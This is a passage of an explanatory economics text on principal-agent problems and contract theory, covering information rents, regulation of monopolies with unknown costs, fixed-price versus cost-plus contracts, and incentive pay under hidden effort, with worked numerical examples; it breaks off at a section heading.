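# Principal-agent problems and contract theory: delegating repeated tasks to several agents with hidden costs

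## The parties, the hidden facts and the contract

A principal-agent problem arises when one person (the principal) hires another (the agent) to do a task, the two want different things, and the agent knows something about the task that the principal does not. A client and her lawyer are one example, and a company's board and its chief executive are another. Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies what the principal can still achieve through the terms she offers.

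Suppose a landlord needs ten stairwells cleaned every month and can choose among four cleaning firms. She is the principal, and each firm is a possible agent. Clean stairs are worth $1,000 a month to her. The job costs a firm either $600 or $800, depending on its wages and equipment. Each firm knows its own cost, but the landlord knows only how likely each figure is. She also cannot watch the cleaning. She has to decide what to pay and, because the job recurs, which firm to hire next month and how much to infer from this month's result.

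Her main tool is the contract, which sets in advance what the agent earns for each result both sides can verify. For example, she might pay the firm $750 if the stairs pass the tenants' inspection and $550 if they fail. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, trace incentive problems to two ingredients, conflicting goals and information that only the agent holds. Both are necessary. If the firm cared about the stairs as much as the landlord does, its private information wouldn't harm her. If it had no private information, she could write every detail of its work into the contract. The basic models also assume that the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and that an honest court enforces whatever the two sign.

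A handful of terms recur throughout the subject.

- The *outside option* is what the agent gets by refusing. A crew that could clear $50 on another job this month has an outside option of $50. Theorists usually set it to zero to save notation.
- The *participation constraint* requires that the agent expect at least as much from the contract as from refusing it. A firm with a cost of $800 turns down an offer of $750.
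- The *incentive constraint* requires that the agent do at least as well by the intended report or effort as by any other. If the landlord promises to pay whatever cost a firm reports, the $600 firm reports $800, and the constraint fails.
- The *first-best* is the outcome the principal would reach if she knew everything the agent knows. Here she would pay $600 to a cheap firm or $800 to a dear one, and the cleaning would go ahead every month, since $1,000 exceeds both.
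- *Limited liability* means that payments can never run from the agent to the principal. The landlord can withhold the fee of a firm that floods the basement, but she cannot collect the repair bill from it.
- *Commitment* is the principal's ability to bind herself to terms she will later wish to change. A landlord who signs a price for the whole year has it. One who can reopen the price each month, after seeing how cheaply the firm works, does not.

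### Hidden cost and hidden effort

The landlord is ignorant of two different things, and they call for different remedies.

The firm's cost is set before anyone signs the contract, but the landlord can't see it. Economists call this hidden cost, hidden information or adverse selection. A bonus for spotless stairs doesn't solve the problem, because a low-cost firm can earn the bonus and still pass itself off as a high-cost one. Offering a choice of terms can help. Suppose each stairwell costs the firm $60 or $80 to clean, and the landlord offers two deals: all ten stairwells for $725, or only six of them for $480. The high-cost firm would lose $75 on the large deal and break even on the small one, so it takes the small one. The low-cost firm would make $125 on the large deal and $120 on the small one, so it takes the large one. The firm's choice therefore reveals its cost. The drawback for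 the landlord is that four stairwells stay dirty if the firm is high-cost, and the firm makes a profit, called the information rent, if it is low-cost. Whether the menu is worth offering depends on how common low-cost firms are.

The agent chooses its effort after signing, which creates a problem usually called hidden action or moral hazard. Economists took the second term from the insurance trade. Adam Smith had already described a case in 1776, when he wrote that French landowners complained of sharecroppers using the landowner's cattle for carting, where the sharecropper kept all the profit, rather than for ploughing, where he kept half. A menu of contracts doesn't solve this problem, because a firm can choose the "careful cleaning" option, sign, and then hurry. The remedy is to make pay depend on results. Suppose care costs the firm an extra $60 and raises the chance of passing inspection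 from 50% to 80%. A fixed price gives the firm no reason to take care. If the fee is higher after a pass than after a failure, care gives the firm an extra 30% chance of earning the difference, so the difference has to be at least $60 ÷ 0.3, or $200.

The second problem arises only when luck affects the result. If careful cleaning always passed and hurried cleaning always failed, the landlord could infer effort from the result, and Laffont and Martimort point out that the conflict would then cost nothing to resolve. The problem of hidden cost arises even without luck, because the landlord can count the clean stairwells perfectly and still not know what it cost to clean them.

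The outcome also depends on whether the firm signs before or after it learns its cost. Suppose it signs before learning whether the job will cost $600 or $800, and the two are equally likely. If it cares only about its average profit, it will accept a flat $700. The landlord then pays on average what she would pay in the first-best, and the firm's later discovery does her no harm. Laffont and Martimort prove a general version of this result. But a firm that discovers a cost of $800 is now losing $100 and would like to walk away. If it can, the landlord must again offer terms that each kind of firm will accept once it knows its cost, and most models of hidden cost start from there.

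In some models, both facts are hidden. The best known, published by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole in 1986, describes a government that regulates a firm or buys from it. In the simplified version in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the firm's final cost is C = β − e, where β is what the cost would be without special effort and e is the amount its manager saves through effort. The government sees C but not β or e. A final cost of $700 might come from a firm that started at $750 and saved $50, or from one that started at $900 and saved $200. The contract must therefore make the manager willing to sign, lead him to choose the right terms for his own β, and then induce him to put in the right effort. In the first-best, he would keep cutting costs until saving another dollar took a dollar's worth of effort.

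This model is easier to solve than it looks because, for a given β, each final cost requires a specific amount of effort. The manager's two secrets therefore reduce to one, which is how burdensome each final cost would be for him to reach. Laffont and Martimort classify such models as "false moral hazard" and treat them as problems of hidden cost.

When luck also affects the result, hidden information and hidden actions remain separate problems and can make each other worse. In one of Laffont and Martimort's examples, an agent with limited liability has a private production cost and also makes an unobserved effort to improve quality. The principal has to pay him the sum of the profits he would have earned from each problem alone, which makes her more willing to exclude high-cost agents altogether. Insurance is more complicated because a driver who lies about his risk may also drive differently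 under the policy he gets by lying. The insurer has to deter both the lie and the change in driving using only the premium and the payout.

### Why theorists can assume honest reports

A principal could design too many procedures to compare one by one, including questionnaires, rounds of haggling and long lists of options. The revelation principle makes this comparison unnecessary, because she can reach the outcome of any elaborate procedure with a simple one in which the agent reports what he privately knows and does best by reporting truthfully.

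To prove this, suppose the landlord runs a complicated negotiation. A low-cost firm that negotiates as well as it can ends up with ten stairwells for $725, and a high-cost firm ends up with six for $480. Now suppose she instead asks each firm for its cost and gives it the deal that a firm with that cost would have reached in the negotiation. A low-cost firm that lies gets the high-cost firm's deal. It could have had that deal in the negotiation by copying the high-cost firm's moves, but it preferred not to, so it has no reason to lie now.

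So if the agent's cost can take only two values, the principal can do no better than to offer a menu of two deals. Finding the best contract then means choosing a few numbers that satisfy the participation and incentive constraints. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on mechanism design (the wider study of how to set the rules of an economic game), Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of this revelation principle in 1973, and Roger Myerson later gave it its most general form. Myerson's 1982 version also covers hidden effort. In it, the agent reports truthfully, the principal recommends a level of effort, and the terms make it in the agent's interest to follow the recommendation.

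The terms make honesty profitable, at the principal's expense, so the argument doesn't assume that contractors are honest people. It does depend heavily on commitment to the contract. Once the low-cost firm has picked the large deal, the landlord knows its cost and would like to cut the price to $600. If the high-cost firm picks the small deal, both sides would gain by adding the other four stairwells at $90 each, since each costs the firm $80 and is worth $100 to the landlord. Laffont and Martimort distinguish breaking a contract, as in the first case, from renegotiating it by mutual consent, as in the second. Either one undermines the scheme. A low-cost firm that expects the price cut will hide its cost, and one that expects the high-cost firm's deal to grow has more to gain by posing as high-cost. In a single transaction, the landlord can avoid renegotiation by letting the firm reveal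 its choice only through the work it does, because by then nothing is left to renegotiate. She can't do this when the same job recurs the next month.

### One contractor or a team

A principal with several agents available may want to choose one of them or combine their work. The landlord wants to choose one firm out of four. Competition among the firms helps her because she can hold an auction or compare their costs, though the firms may respond by colluding. Someone assembling a film crew wants many people to contribute to one result, and the problem is that some may free ride.

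Suppose four cleaners work as a partnership and split their takings equally. An extra hour from one of them earns the group $40, and he would need at least $20 to make it worth his trouble. His share is only $10, so he doesn't work the hour. To give every partner the full $40 reward for his own hour, the partnership would have to pay out $160 for each $40 it took in. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, concluded that a team needs an outside principal who lets total pay fall short of total earnings. She can promise each member his wage if the group's output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short, so that a single slacker loses his whole wage. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had argued in 1972 that firms have owners in order to monitor the workers. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains that, on Holmström's argument, even shareholders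 who monitor nobody are useful, because they can keep the money the team forfeits. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that this solution does not always work when the members dislike risk.

*Online Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) studies free riding in teams when the principal meets possible members one at a time and must offer each a fixed share of the project's return on the spot, without knowing who will turn up later. The agents decide whether to work after the last offer. An agent collects his share if the project succeeds, whether or not he worked, so he works only if his share of the expected return he would add covers his cost. Suppose a project returns $1,000 if it succeeds, and an agent with a 20% share can raise the chance of success by ten percentage points. Working gains him $20 on average, so he stays idle if the work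 costs him $30.

Dütting and colleagues found a hiring rule that guarantees the principal at least a constant fraction of what she could earn if she knew in advance who would appear, however many candidates there are. The guarantee requires each extra worker to add less when more people are already working. Under this rule, the principal deliberately overpays and tolerates some shirking. If every agent must instead have a reason to decide as soon as he gets his offer, no such guarantee exists, and the worst-case loss grows with the number of candidates.

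When a team does a task, nobody can tell whose work produced the result. The landlord avoids this problem by hiring one firm at a time, so she knows which firm worked on the stairs. From here on, the principal likewise chooses one agent for each task.

### A short history

Formal models of the problem date from the 1970s. Stephen Ross set out the case of one principal, one agent and hidden effort in 1973. James Mirrlees followed in 1975, and Holmström (2018) credits him with the first general treatment of how to motivate an agent to work diligently. Holmström himself and Steven Shavell published their own versions in 1979. Hidden costs entered the theory mainly through work on monopoly regulation and government procurement. In 1979 Martin Loeb and Wesley Magat proposed a scheme that led the regulated firm to produce the right amount but gave it the entire gain. In 1982 David Baron and Myerson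 worked out what a regulator should do if she wants to leave the firm less profit, but they took the firm's costs as given. In the same year David Sappington let the firm lower its costs through hidden effort, but considered only linear contracts. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Laffont and Tirole with dropping this restriction in their 1986 model and studying what form the best contract takes. Tirole received the Nobel prize in economics in 2014 for his analysis of market power and regulation; Laffont had died ten years earlier. The 2016 prize went to Oliver Hart and Holmström for contract theory. Hart's share recognised work on contracts that cannot cover every eventuality. The Nobel Prize's *Contract theory* (2016) explains that such contracts must instead specify who has the right to decide when the parties disagree.

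## Hiring one contractor whose cost is private

A buyer has one job to give out, worth $100 to her, and only one contractor can do it. He knows what it would cost him, but she knows only that the cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. She names a price, and he takes it or leaves it.

He accepts any price that covers his cost, so he accepts a price p with probability p/100. If he accepts, she keeps 100 − p. Her expected gain is (100 − p) × p/100, which is largest at p = 50. At that price she gains $50 half the time, or $25 on average. A contractor who accepts has an average cost of $25, so his average profit is $25, or $12.50 when refusals are included.

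If she knew his cost, she would pay exactly that and the job would always go ahead, for an average gain of $50. At a price of $50, the two of them share an average of only $37.50. The other $12.50 is lost because the contractor turns down jobs that would cost him between $50 and $100, even though they are worth doing.

Some of these jobs would get done at a higher price, but she would lose more than she gained. Raising the price from $50 to $51 adds one chance in a hundred of a deal worth $49 to her, a gain of 49 cents on average. But she also pays an extra dollar in the fifty cases out of a hundred in which he would have accepted $50, which costs her 50 cents on average.

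She earns her $25 only if she can commit to that price. A contractor who expects her to offer $75 after a refusal may refuse the first offer even if his cost is $40.

### Two possible costs and a choice of quantity

Most buyers can also choose how much to buy. Suppose an office manager buys repair work by the hour. The first hour is worth about $100 to her, and each further hour is worth $1 less than the one before. The contractor's cost is $20 or $40 an hour, with equal probability. If she knew the cost, she would buy until the last hour was worth just what it cost. She would buy 80 hours from a low-cost contractor for $1,600, or 60 hours from a high-cost one for $2,400.

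Offering both deals and letting the contractor choose doesn't work, because a low-cost contractor would pick the 60-hour deal. It pays him $2,400 for work that costs him $1,200, while the 80-hour deal leaves him no profit. To get him to choose the 80-hour deal, she has to raise its pay until he makes $1,200 there too. This profit is his information rent, and it equals the difference in hourly cost times the number of hours in the *high-cost* contractor's deal.

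She can therefore reduce the rent by cutting hours from the high-cost deal, which the low-cost contractor never takes. Cutting it from 60 hours to 59 loses her almost nothing, because the sixtieth hour was worth about what it cost, and it saves her $20 whenever the contractor turns out to be low-cost. Each further cut removes a more valuable hour, so she stops when another cut would lose her more than it saves on average.

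In general, let S(q) be the value of q units to the buyer and S′(q) the value of the last unit. The cost per unit is c_L with probability ν and c_H otherwise. She stops cutting when the expected loss from giving up one more unit equals the expected saving in rent:

(1 − ν)[S′(q_H) − c_H] = ν(c_H − c_L)

Dividing by 1 − ν gives the condition that Laffont and Martimort put at the centre of their account:

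S′(q_H) = c_H + [ν/(1 − ν)](c_H − c_L)

In the example, the right-hand side is 40 + 20 = 60, so she buys 40 hours instead of 60 from a high-cost contractor. The table compares this menu with the alternatives.

| What the buyer does | Low-cost deal | High-cost deal | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the cost and pays it | 80 hours, $1,600 | 60 hours, $2,400 | $2,500 |
| Keeps the efficient hours, cost hidden | 80 hours, $2,800 | 60 hours, $2,400 | $1,900 |
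| Offers the best menu | 80 hours, $2,400 | 40 hours, $1,600 | $2,000 |
| Hires only a low-cost contractor | 80 hours, $1,600 | none | $1,600 |

The low-cost contractor still works the efficient 80 hours. Cutting those hours would not reduce the rent, because the high-cost contractor has no reason to pose as low-cost. If he did, he would receive $2,400 for work that cost him $3,200.

A low-cost contractor earns the most rent when the buyer thinks low-cost contractors are rare. If only a quarter of contractors are low-cost, she buys about 53 hours from a high-cost one, and a low-cost one makes $1,067. If half are low-cost, he makes $800. Once three-quarters are, she stops hiring high-cost contractors, and the low-cost one makes nothing. Laffont and Martimort show that she never excludes the high-cost contractor if the very first unit is valuable enough, but exclusion returns if there is a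 fixed cost or a good outside option.

They find the same pattern in other trades. A lender who can't tell which borrowers are productive lends too little to the unproductive ones. A manufacturer who can't tell keen customers from indifferent ones makes the cheap model worse than it needs to be. They argue that this doesn't justify government intervention on efficiency grounds alone, because an official would know no more about the contractor's cost than the buyer does.

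### Any number of possible costs

When costs can take any value in a range, each contractor can claim a cost slightly higher than his own. If he overstates his cost by a dollar, he earns a dollar more on every unit than a contractor who really has the cost he reports. His profit must therefore rise by q(c), the quantity bought from a contractor with cost c, for each dollar his cost falls. Adding up these increases from the highest possible cost down to a contractor's own cost gives his rent.

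Now suppose the buyer asks for one more unit from a contractor with cost c. She pays c for it, and she also has to leave an extra dollar per dollar of cost difference to everyone cheaper. Write F(c) for the probability that the cost is c or less, and f(c) for the density at c, which measures how common contractors with that exact cost are. Laffont and Martimort's rule for this case is

S′(q(c)) = c + F(c)/f(c)

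The right-hand side is the contractor's *virtual cost*. The buyer acts as if the work cost this much, although she never pays that amount as such. F(c) is zero at the lowest possible cost, so the most efficient contractor again does the efficient amount of work.

We can check this method against the opening example, where F(c) = c/100 and f(c) = 1/100, so F(c)/f(c) = c and the virtual cost is 2c. The job is worth $100, so she should have it done whenever 2c is at most 100, which she achieves by offering a price of $50. Averaging 100 − 2c over the cases in which she hires, and counting zero for the rest, gives an average gain of $25. Both results match the opening example.

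This result is stronger than the calculation at the start of the section, which compared only prices. The virtual-cost rule covers every menu, so by the revelation principle no other procedure would earn her more than $25.

The rule requires that F(c)/f(c) not fall as c rises, which holds for most familiar single-peaked distributions. If the ratio falls steeply enough, the rule would have the buyer take more units from a costlier contractor than from a cheaper one. No menu can achieve that, because the cheaper contractor would always take the larger deal. The buyer then has to offer the same deal to contractors across a range of costs.

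### Regulating a monopoly

A public regulator may care somewhat about a firm's profit, since the firm's owners are citizens too. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) models a regulator who maximises consumers' gains plus a fraction α of the firm's profit. The regulator knows the demand for the product but not the cost of making it. The firm reports its cost, and a rule fixed in advance sets a price and a subsidy or tax for each report. The rule must satisfy the participation and incentive constraints.

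A dollar of rent now costs the regulator only 1 − α, because she values part of it. The regulated price is therefore

p(c) = c + (1 − α)F(c)/f(c)

as Wei and Zou (2026), in *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy*, write the condition for the case in which the regulator can use subsidies freely. If α = 1, the price equals the cost of one more unit. This is efficient, as under Loeb and Magat's scheme. For any smaller α, every firm except the cheapest charges more than its cost.

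Suppose consumers buy 100 − p units at a price of p dollars, unit costs are again spread evenly from $0 to $100, and α is one half. The price is then 1.5 times the reported cost. A firm with a cost of $20 sells 70 units at $30 and earns $700 in the market, and the regulator adds a subsidy of $933. A firm with a cost of $40 sells 40 units at $60, earns $800 and pays $267 of it in tax. If the $20 firm claimed a cost of $40, it would end up with $1,333 after tax, compared with $1,633 if it told the truth. A firm whose cost is above about $67 doesn't operate.

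The example has no fixed cost. When a firm does have one, Baron and Myerson's regulator lets it operate only if consumers' gains at the regulated price cover that cost, as Amador and Bagwell (2022) explain in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*.

### When the buyer can see the final cost

The regulator in Baron and Myerson's model never looks at the firm's accounts. In *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, Laffont and Tirole (1986) let the regulator see the final cost C = β − e, but not the starting cost β or the saving e.

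Given this information, the buyer's options range between two common contracts. Under a *fixed-price* contract, the firm receives a set sum and keeps every dollar it saves. Its manager therefore makes the right amount of effort, but a firm that started with a low cost also keeps the extra profit from it. Under a *cost-plus* contract, also called cost reimbursement, the buyer pays the actual cost of the work plus a set fee. A firm that started with a low cost then earns no extra profit from it, but its manager has no reason to save anything.

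Suppose a city needs a repair whose starting cost is equally likely to be anything from $600 to $700. The manager can reduce that cost by e dollars with effort worth e²/200 dollars to him. The first dollar saved takes almost no effort, and the hundredth takes a dollar's worth. Under cost-plus, the city pays $650 on average. A fixed price must also be $650 if even a firm with a starting cost of $700 is to accept it, since that firm would cut its cost to $600 with $50 worth of effort, so the two contracts cost the city the same on average.

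It can do better by offering contracts in between, under which the firm bears part of its own cost. A firm whose starting cost is a dollar lower than another's can reach the same final cost with a dollar's less saving. The effort this spares it is its information rent, and the rent is larger the harder the costlier firm has to work. So the city asks less effort of firms with high starting costs, for the same reason that the office manager bought fewer hours. Write ψ(e) for the cost of effort, ψ′(e) for the cost of saving the last dollar and ψ″(e) for the rate at which that cost rises. A city that puts no weight on the firm's profit chooses

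ψ′(e) = 1 − [F(β)/f(β)]ψ″(e)

Without the last term, this would be the first-best effort. Here is what the rule gives for three of the possible firms.

| Starting cost | The contract the firm picks | Saving | Final cost | City pays | Firm's profit after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | A flat $600 | $100 | $500 | $600 | $50 |
| $650 | $325 plus half its final cost | $50 | $600 | $625 | $12.50 |
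| $700 | Its final cost | $0 | $700 | $700 | $0 |

The most efficient firm picks the fixed price and the least efficient picks reimbursement, so the city doesn't need to know which is which. A firm with a starting cost of $700 would lose $50 on the flat $600, even with full effort. A firm with a starting cost of $600 would make only $37.50 on the middle contract and nothing on reimbursement. With the full menu, which has a contract for every starting cost, the city pays $633 on average. If it knew every firm's starting cost, it would pay $600 on average, so the menu's saving of about $17 is a third of what the city would save with that knowledge.

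Each contract in the menu pays the firm a fixed sum plus a constant share of its cost. If bad weather or a bookkeeping error changes the final cost by an amount that averages zero, a firm that cares only about its average profit therefore still chooses the same contract and makes the same effort.

### Evidence from French city transport

Gagnepain and Ivaldi (2002), in *Incentive regulatory policies*, applied the theory to buses and trams in 59 French urban areas with more than 100,000 inhabitants, excluding Paris, Lyon and Marseille, between 1985 and 1993. In each area a local authority set fares and routes, and one operator ran the service under either a fixed-price or a cost-plus contract. The operator knew far more than the authority about how many drivers a route needed and how traffic affected costs.

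The data don't record inefficiency or effort, so the two economists inferred both. In their cost equation, each network has its own hidden inefficiency, which raises the amount of labour it needs. An operator on a fixed-price contract works to reduce it until saving another franc isn't worth the effort. An operator on a cost-plus contract makes no effort. The economists compared this equation with an ordinary one that leaves out hidden inefficiency and effort, and a statistical test strongly favoured theirs.

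Gagnepain and Ivaldi estimate that a fixed-price contract lowers average cost by about 4% for a network of average size facing average wages and prices. In the raw data, however, average costs are 30% higher in the fixed-price networks. They attribute this to differences in scale, which their equation controls for, so the estimate depends on the equation being right.

They also ranked the networks by how far hidden inefficiency raised their costs. The best 16 all had fixed-price contracts, and their excess cost was close to zero. Of the next 21, 17 had cost-plus contracts, and the excess was about 4%. The two groups had started out about equally inefficient, at 0.096 and 0.116 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the equation set effort to zero under cost-plus, some gap was bound to appear. The gap is therefore less persuasive evidence that fixed prices induce effort than the better fit of the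 whole equation.

The study can't test whether firms sort themselves as Laffont and Tirole predict, because the authorities did not offer menus. They renewed contracts automatically, hardly any network switched between the two types of contract, and Gagnepain and Ivaldi trace the choice of contract to local history and politics. If operators had chosen from a well-designed menu, the efficient ones would have taken fixed-price contracts. But when Gagnepain and Ivaldi allowed the spread of inefficiency to differ between the two types, they found no significant difference.

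Gagnepain and Ivaldi then calculated what each area would gain from an optimal menu, assuming that the regulator knew only the lowest and highest inefficiency in the whole sample. Even with so little information, every cost-plus network in their published table would gain, including Bordeaux by 24.8 million francs. The fixed-price networks would lose, in Lille's case by 11.5 million francs, and in several of them even a regulator who knew everything could hardly improve on the existing contract. Gagnepain and Ivaldi conjecture that authorities using fixed prices already know their operators well.

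That is plausible, since setting a fixed price requires a good guess at the operator's cost. But the calculations also rest on an estimate that raising a franc in tax does 0.40 francs of harm on average, and that estimate depends on the assumption that the authorities were already setting fares in the public interest.

### How much a simple menu captures

For the areas still on cost-plus, Gagnepain and Ivaldi recommend letting the operator choose between a fixed price and cost-plus, which is much simpler than offering the full menu. *Simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement and regulation* (Rogerson, 2003) shows that the best such pair secures at least three-quarters of what the full menu gains when starting costs are evenly spread and the cost of effort rises with the square of the saving.

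The repair example fits these assumptions. Suppose the city offers a choice of a flat $600 or full reimbursement. A firm whose cost starts at $650 just breaks even on the flat price, so the half of firms with lower costs take it and the rest choose reimbursement. The city pays $637.50 on average, which is $12.50 less than under pure cost-plus. The full menu saves $16.67, so the simple pair achieves exactly three-quarters of the full menu's savings.

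Chu and Sappington (2007), in *Simple Cost-Sharing Contracts*, found that Rogerson's pair can do poorly when costs are not evenly spread and high costs are more likely than low ones, because a fixed price lets a firm keep all of its cost advantage. They replaced the fixed price with a contract under which the firm bears only part of its cost, and kept reimbursement as the alternative. This new pair always secures more than 73% of the full gain in the settings they studied. The buyer still needs to know how costs are distributed to pick the right fixed price or the right share.

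### Buying without knowing the odds

The most serious practical objection to everything above is that the rules for quantities, prices and effort all depend on the cost distribution F and its density f, and it's far from obvious how a buyer would learn them. If she sets a price of $50 because she believes costs are spread evenly from $0 to $100, but they actually start at $60, she hires nobody.

One response is to pay for better information. In *When is Knowledge Acquisition Socially Beneficial in the Laffont–Tirole Regulatory Framework?*, Zimper and Molefinyane (2021) let the regulator hire an expert who gives her better but still imperfect information about the firm's cost. The more harm taxes do, the more she gains from avoiding excess rent, but taxes also fund the expert's fee, so the harm from taxes doesn't by itself determine whether she should hire one.

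A more radical response is to use terms that work tolerably well whatever the supplier's cost is. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2025), in *Procurement without Priors*, propose that the buyer pay the supplier a constant share of the value of his output to her. She needs to know her own demand but nothing about his cost.

Suppose q units are worth 2√q to her, so that a 1% rise in price would cut her purchases by about 2%. If she gives the supplier half of that value, he expands until his half of the last unit's value equals his cost. With a constant unit cost of c, he supplies 1/(4c²) units, which are worth 1/c to her, and she keeps 1/(2c). Had she known c, she could have kept 1/c. She therefore gets exactly half of the possible gain, whatever c is. The supplier gets a quarter, and the last quarter is lost. These are the same proportions as in the $50 example, but here she does not need to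 know the odds.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that no other scheme guarantees her a larger fraction, and that the guarantee still holds when the supplier's unit cost rises with output. The size of the fraction depends on how strongly her purchases respond to price. It is close to 100% when a 1% change in price changes her purchases by barely more than 1%, and it falls towards 1/e, or about 37%, as her purchases become extremely responsive.

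The guarantee requires that the supplier can vary how much he delivers. If the buyer offers less than $100 for a single indivisible job worth $100 to her, a supplier whose cost is just above the offer will refuse, and she gets none of the available gain. Worst-case *regret* is a better measure for single jobs. Guo and Shmaya (2025) use it to judge policies in *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, where it is the largest amount by which the regulator could fall short of what she would have achieved with full knowledge of the firm.

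By this yardstick, the best price in the opening example is again $50, even though the buyer now knows only that the contractor's cost lies between $0 and $100. If she sets a price p and he would have worked for nothing, she has overpaid by p. If his cost is just above p, she has missed a gain of nearly 100 − p. The larger of these two figures is smallest when p is $50. The match with the earlier answer is partly luck, because the two methods would give different prices under another distribution, but it suggests that the original answer was less fragile than it looked.

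Guo and Shmaya's regulator faces a harder problem than Baron and Myerson's, because she knows neither the firm's costs nor the demand for its product, only the most that any consumer would pay. If she cares only about consumers, her best policy is to cap the firm's revenue per unit, which an ordinary price cap does. A low cap protects consumers but may drive out a firm that ought to produce, and the best cap balances these risks. If she values profit as much as consumers' gains, she subsidizes each unit sold by the difference between its price and a target, and caps the total subsidy so that the firm doesn't produce far too much. If she values profit but gives it less weight than consumers' gains, she combines the price cap, the subsidy and the limit on the total subsidy.

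Regret is an amount of money, so cases in which a lot is at stake have the most influence on the policy that minimises it. Bergemann and colleagues prefer a ratio, which gives small and large contracts the same weight, because a government department needs one purchasing rule for both. Neither method uses anything the buyer knows about likely costs. If her beliefs are well founded, she can earn more on average by acting on them.

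### Regulating without subsidies

In the Baron-Myerson example, a firm with a unit cost of $20 received a subsidy of $933. Many regulators can't pay subsidies. European Union rules, for instance, restrict state aid, and Wei and Zou cite a French ferry company that had to repay €220 million. They rework Baron and Myerson's problem for a regulator who can tax the firm but not subsidise it.

Without subsidies, she can't pay a firm to admit that its costs are low. She can instead let it set its own price, as long as that price is low enough. Under fairly simple conditions, Wei and Zou find that the best policy is a *progressive price cap*. The firm pays no tax up to a certain price, and above that the tax per unit rises with the price. Suppose again that consumers buy 100 − p units, and that the tax per unit is half of the amount by which the firm's price exceeds $50. If a firm charges $60, the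 tax adds $5, consumers pay $65, and sales fall from 40 units to 35. Low-cost firms charge less than the threshold, firms with middling costs charge exactly the threshold, and only high-cost firms charge more.

The tax discourages high prices, but in the same figures, consumers who face a high-cost firm pay even more than they would without it. Wei and Zou therefore also identify when the regulator should leave the monopoly alone. This is more likely when demand responds little to price, high costs are common, or she doesn't much mind the firm making a profit.

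Amador and Bagwell rule out taxes as well as subsidies. They give conditions under which the best policy is a price cap set so that the highest-cost firm the regulator wants to keep just breaks even. This cap is optimal even though the firm in their model can't reduce its costs, whereas economists have usually defended price caps, which are common in practice, as a way to encourage firms to cut costs. The regulator must know the distribution of costs to set the cap. In Guo and Shmaya's model, a regulator who cares only about consumers can also rely on a price cap, without using subsidies or knowing the distribution.

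## Paying for effort that cannot be observed

A publisher sends a salesman to call on one customer. A sale is worth $20 to the publisher. The chance of a sale is 0.8 if the salesman prepares for the visit, which is $2 worth of trouble to him, and 0.4 if he doesn't. The publisher can see whether he makes the sale but not whether he prepared, and he has no other way to earn money that day.

Preparing is clearly worthwhile, since it adds $8 to the average result. If the publisher could watch him, she would pay him $2 for doing it and keep $14 on average. A flat wage would fail here as it did with the cleaning firm, so suppose she pays a bonus b for a sale and nothing otherwise. He expects 0.8b − 2 if he prepares and 0.4b if he doesn't. He therefore prepares only if the bonus is at least $5. In general, when effort costs c and raises the chance of success from p₀ to p₁, the smallest bonus that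 works is

b = c/(p₁ − p₀)

She pays the $5 bonus in 80% of cases, or $4 on average. His effort costs him $2, so he makes a profit of $2, and she keeps $12. His profit is a rent, but unlike the information rent in the last section, it doesn't depend on his costs being secret. An unprepared salesman would still collect the bonus 40% of the time, for an average of $2, so he must make at least that much profit when he prepares. The lecture notes *Microeconomics 2* (2012) give the general formula for the rent, p₀c/(p₁ − p₀), where c is the cost of effort and p₁ and p₀ are the chances of a sale with and without it. If an unprepared salesman never sold anything, a bonus of $2.50 would be enough and the rent would be zero.

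Effort is expensive to induce when it has little effect on the results. If preparing raised the chance of a sale only from 0.7 to 0.8, the bonus would have to be $20, the whole value of the sale. The rent also makes the publisher forgo some effort that is worth having. With the original odds, preparing is worthwhile whenever a sale is worth more than $5, but she gains from paying for it only when a sale is worth more than $10.

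The salesman keeps his rent only because he can't pay her. If he could, she could charge him $2 for the job before the visit, still offer the $5 bonus and end up with the full $14. She could also sell him the customer outright for $14 and let him keep the $20, and he would then prepare for his own sake. *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (Stole, 1993) shows that selling the enterprise to the agent achieves the first-best whenever the agent doesn't mind risk. But *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) assumes limited liability because a salesperson doesn't typically buy the company from its owner.

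### When the agent dislikes risk

Now suppose the salesman has savings but dislikes risk. He values an income of w dollars at √w, so each extra dollar matters less to him than the one before. He could earn $100 elsewhere, which he values at 10, and the effort of preparing takes away 2 on the same scale. If the publisher could watch him, she would pay him a fixed $144 to prepare. He values that at 12, or 10 after subtracting the effort, so he would be as well off as in the other job.

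The publisher can't watch the salesman, so his pay has to depend on the sale. By the bonus formula, he must value his pay after a sale at 2/0.4 = 5 more than his pay after a failure. The lowest wages that do this and still persuade him to take the job are $169 after a sale and $64 after a failure, which he values at 13 and 8. They average $148, which is $4 more than she would pay if she could watch him. Unlike the rent in the first example, this *risk premium* leaves him no better off, because it only compensates him for a risk that the publisher, who doesn't mind risk, could have borne without compensation. With this salesman, preparing is worthwhile if a sale is worth more than $110, but she pays for it only if a sale is worth more than $120.

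The gamble also creates a commitment problem. Once the agent has prepared, the bonus can no longer affect his effort, and both he and the principal would gain from replacing it with a guaranteed payment between $144 and $148. But if he expects her to offer this, he has no reason to prepare. Stole notes that the principal must therefore commit not to renegotiate.

James Mirrlees found in the 1970s that very large and very rare penalties can nearly eliminate the risk premium. Suppose the results of the agent's work follow a bell curve and effort moves the whole curve upwards. A disastrous result is then many times more likely from an idle agent than from a hard-working one. The principal can pay a flat wage and impose a ruinous penalty after a disaster, which a hard-working agent will almost never suffer. The harsher and rarer she makes the penalty, the closer she gets to the first-best. According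 to *Microeconomics 2*, nobody does this because agents can't pay unlimited fines and the principal would have to know the exact probabilities of events that almost never happen.

### Which results should affect pay

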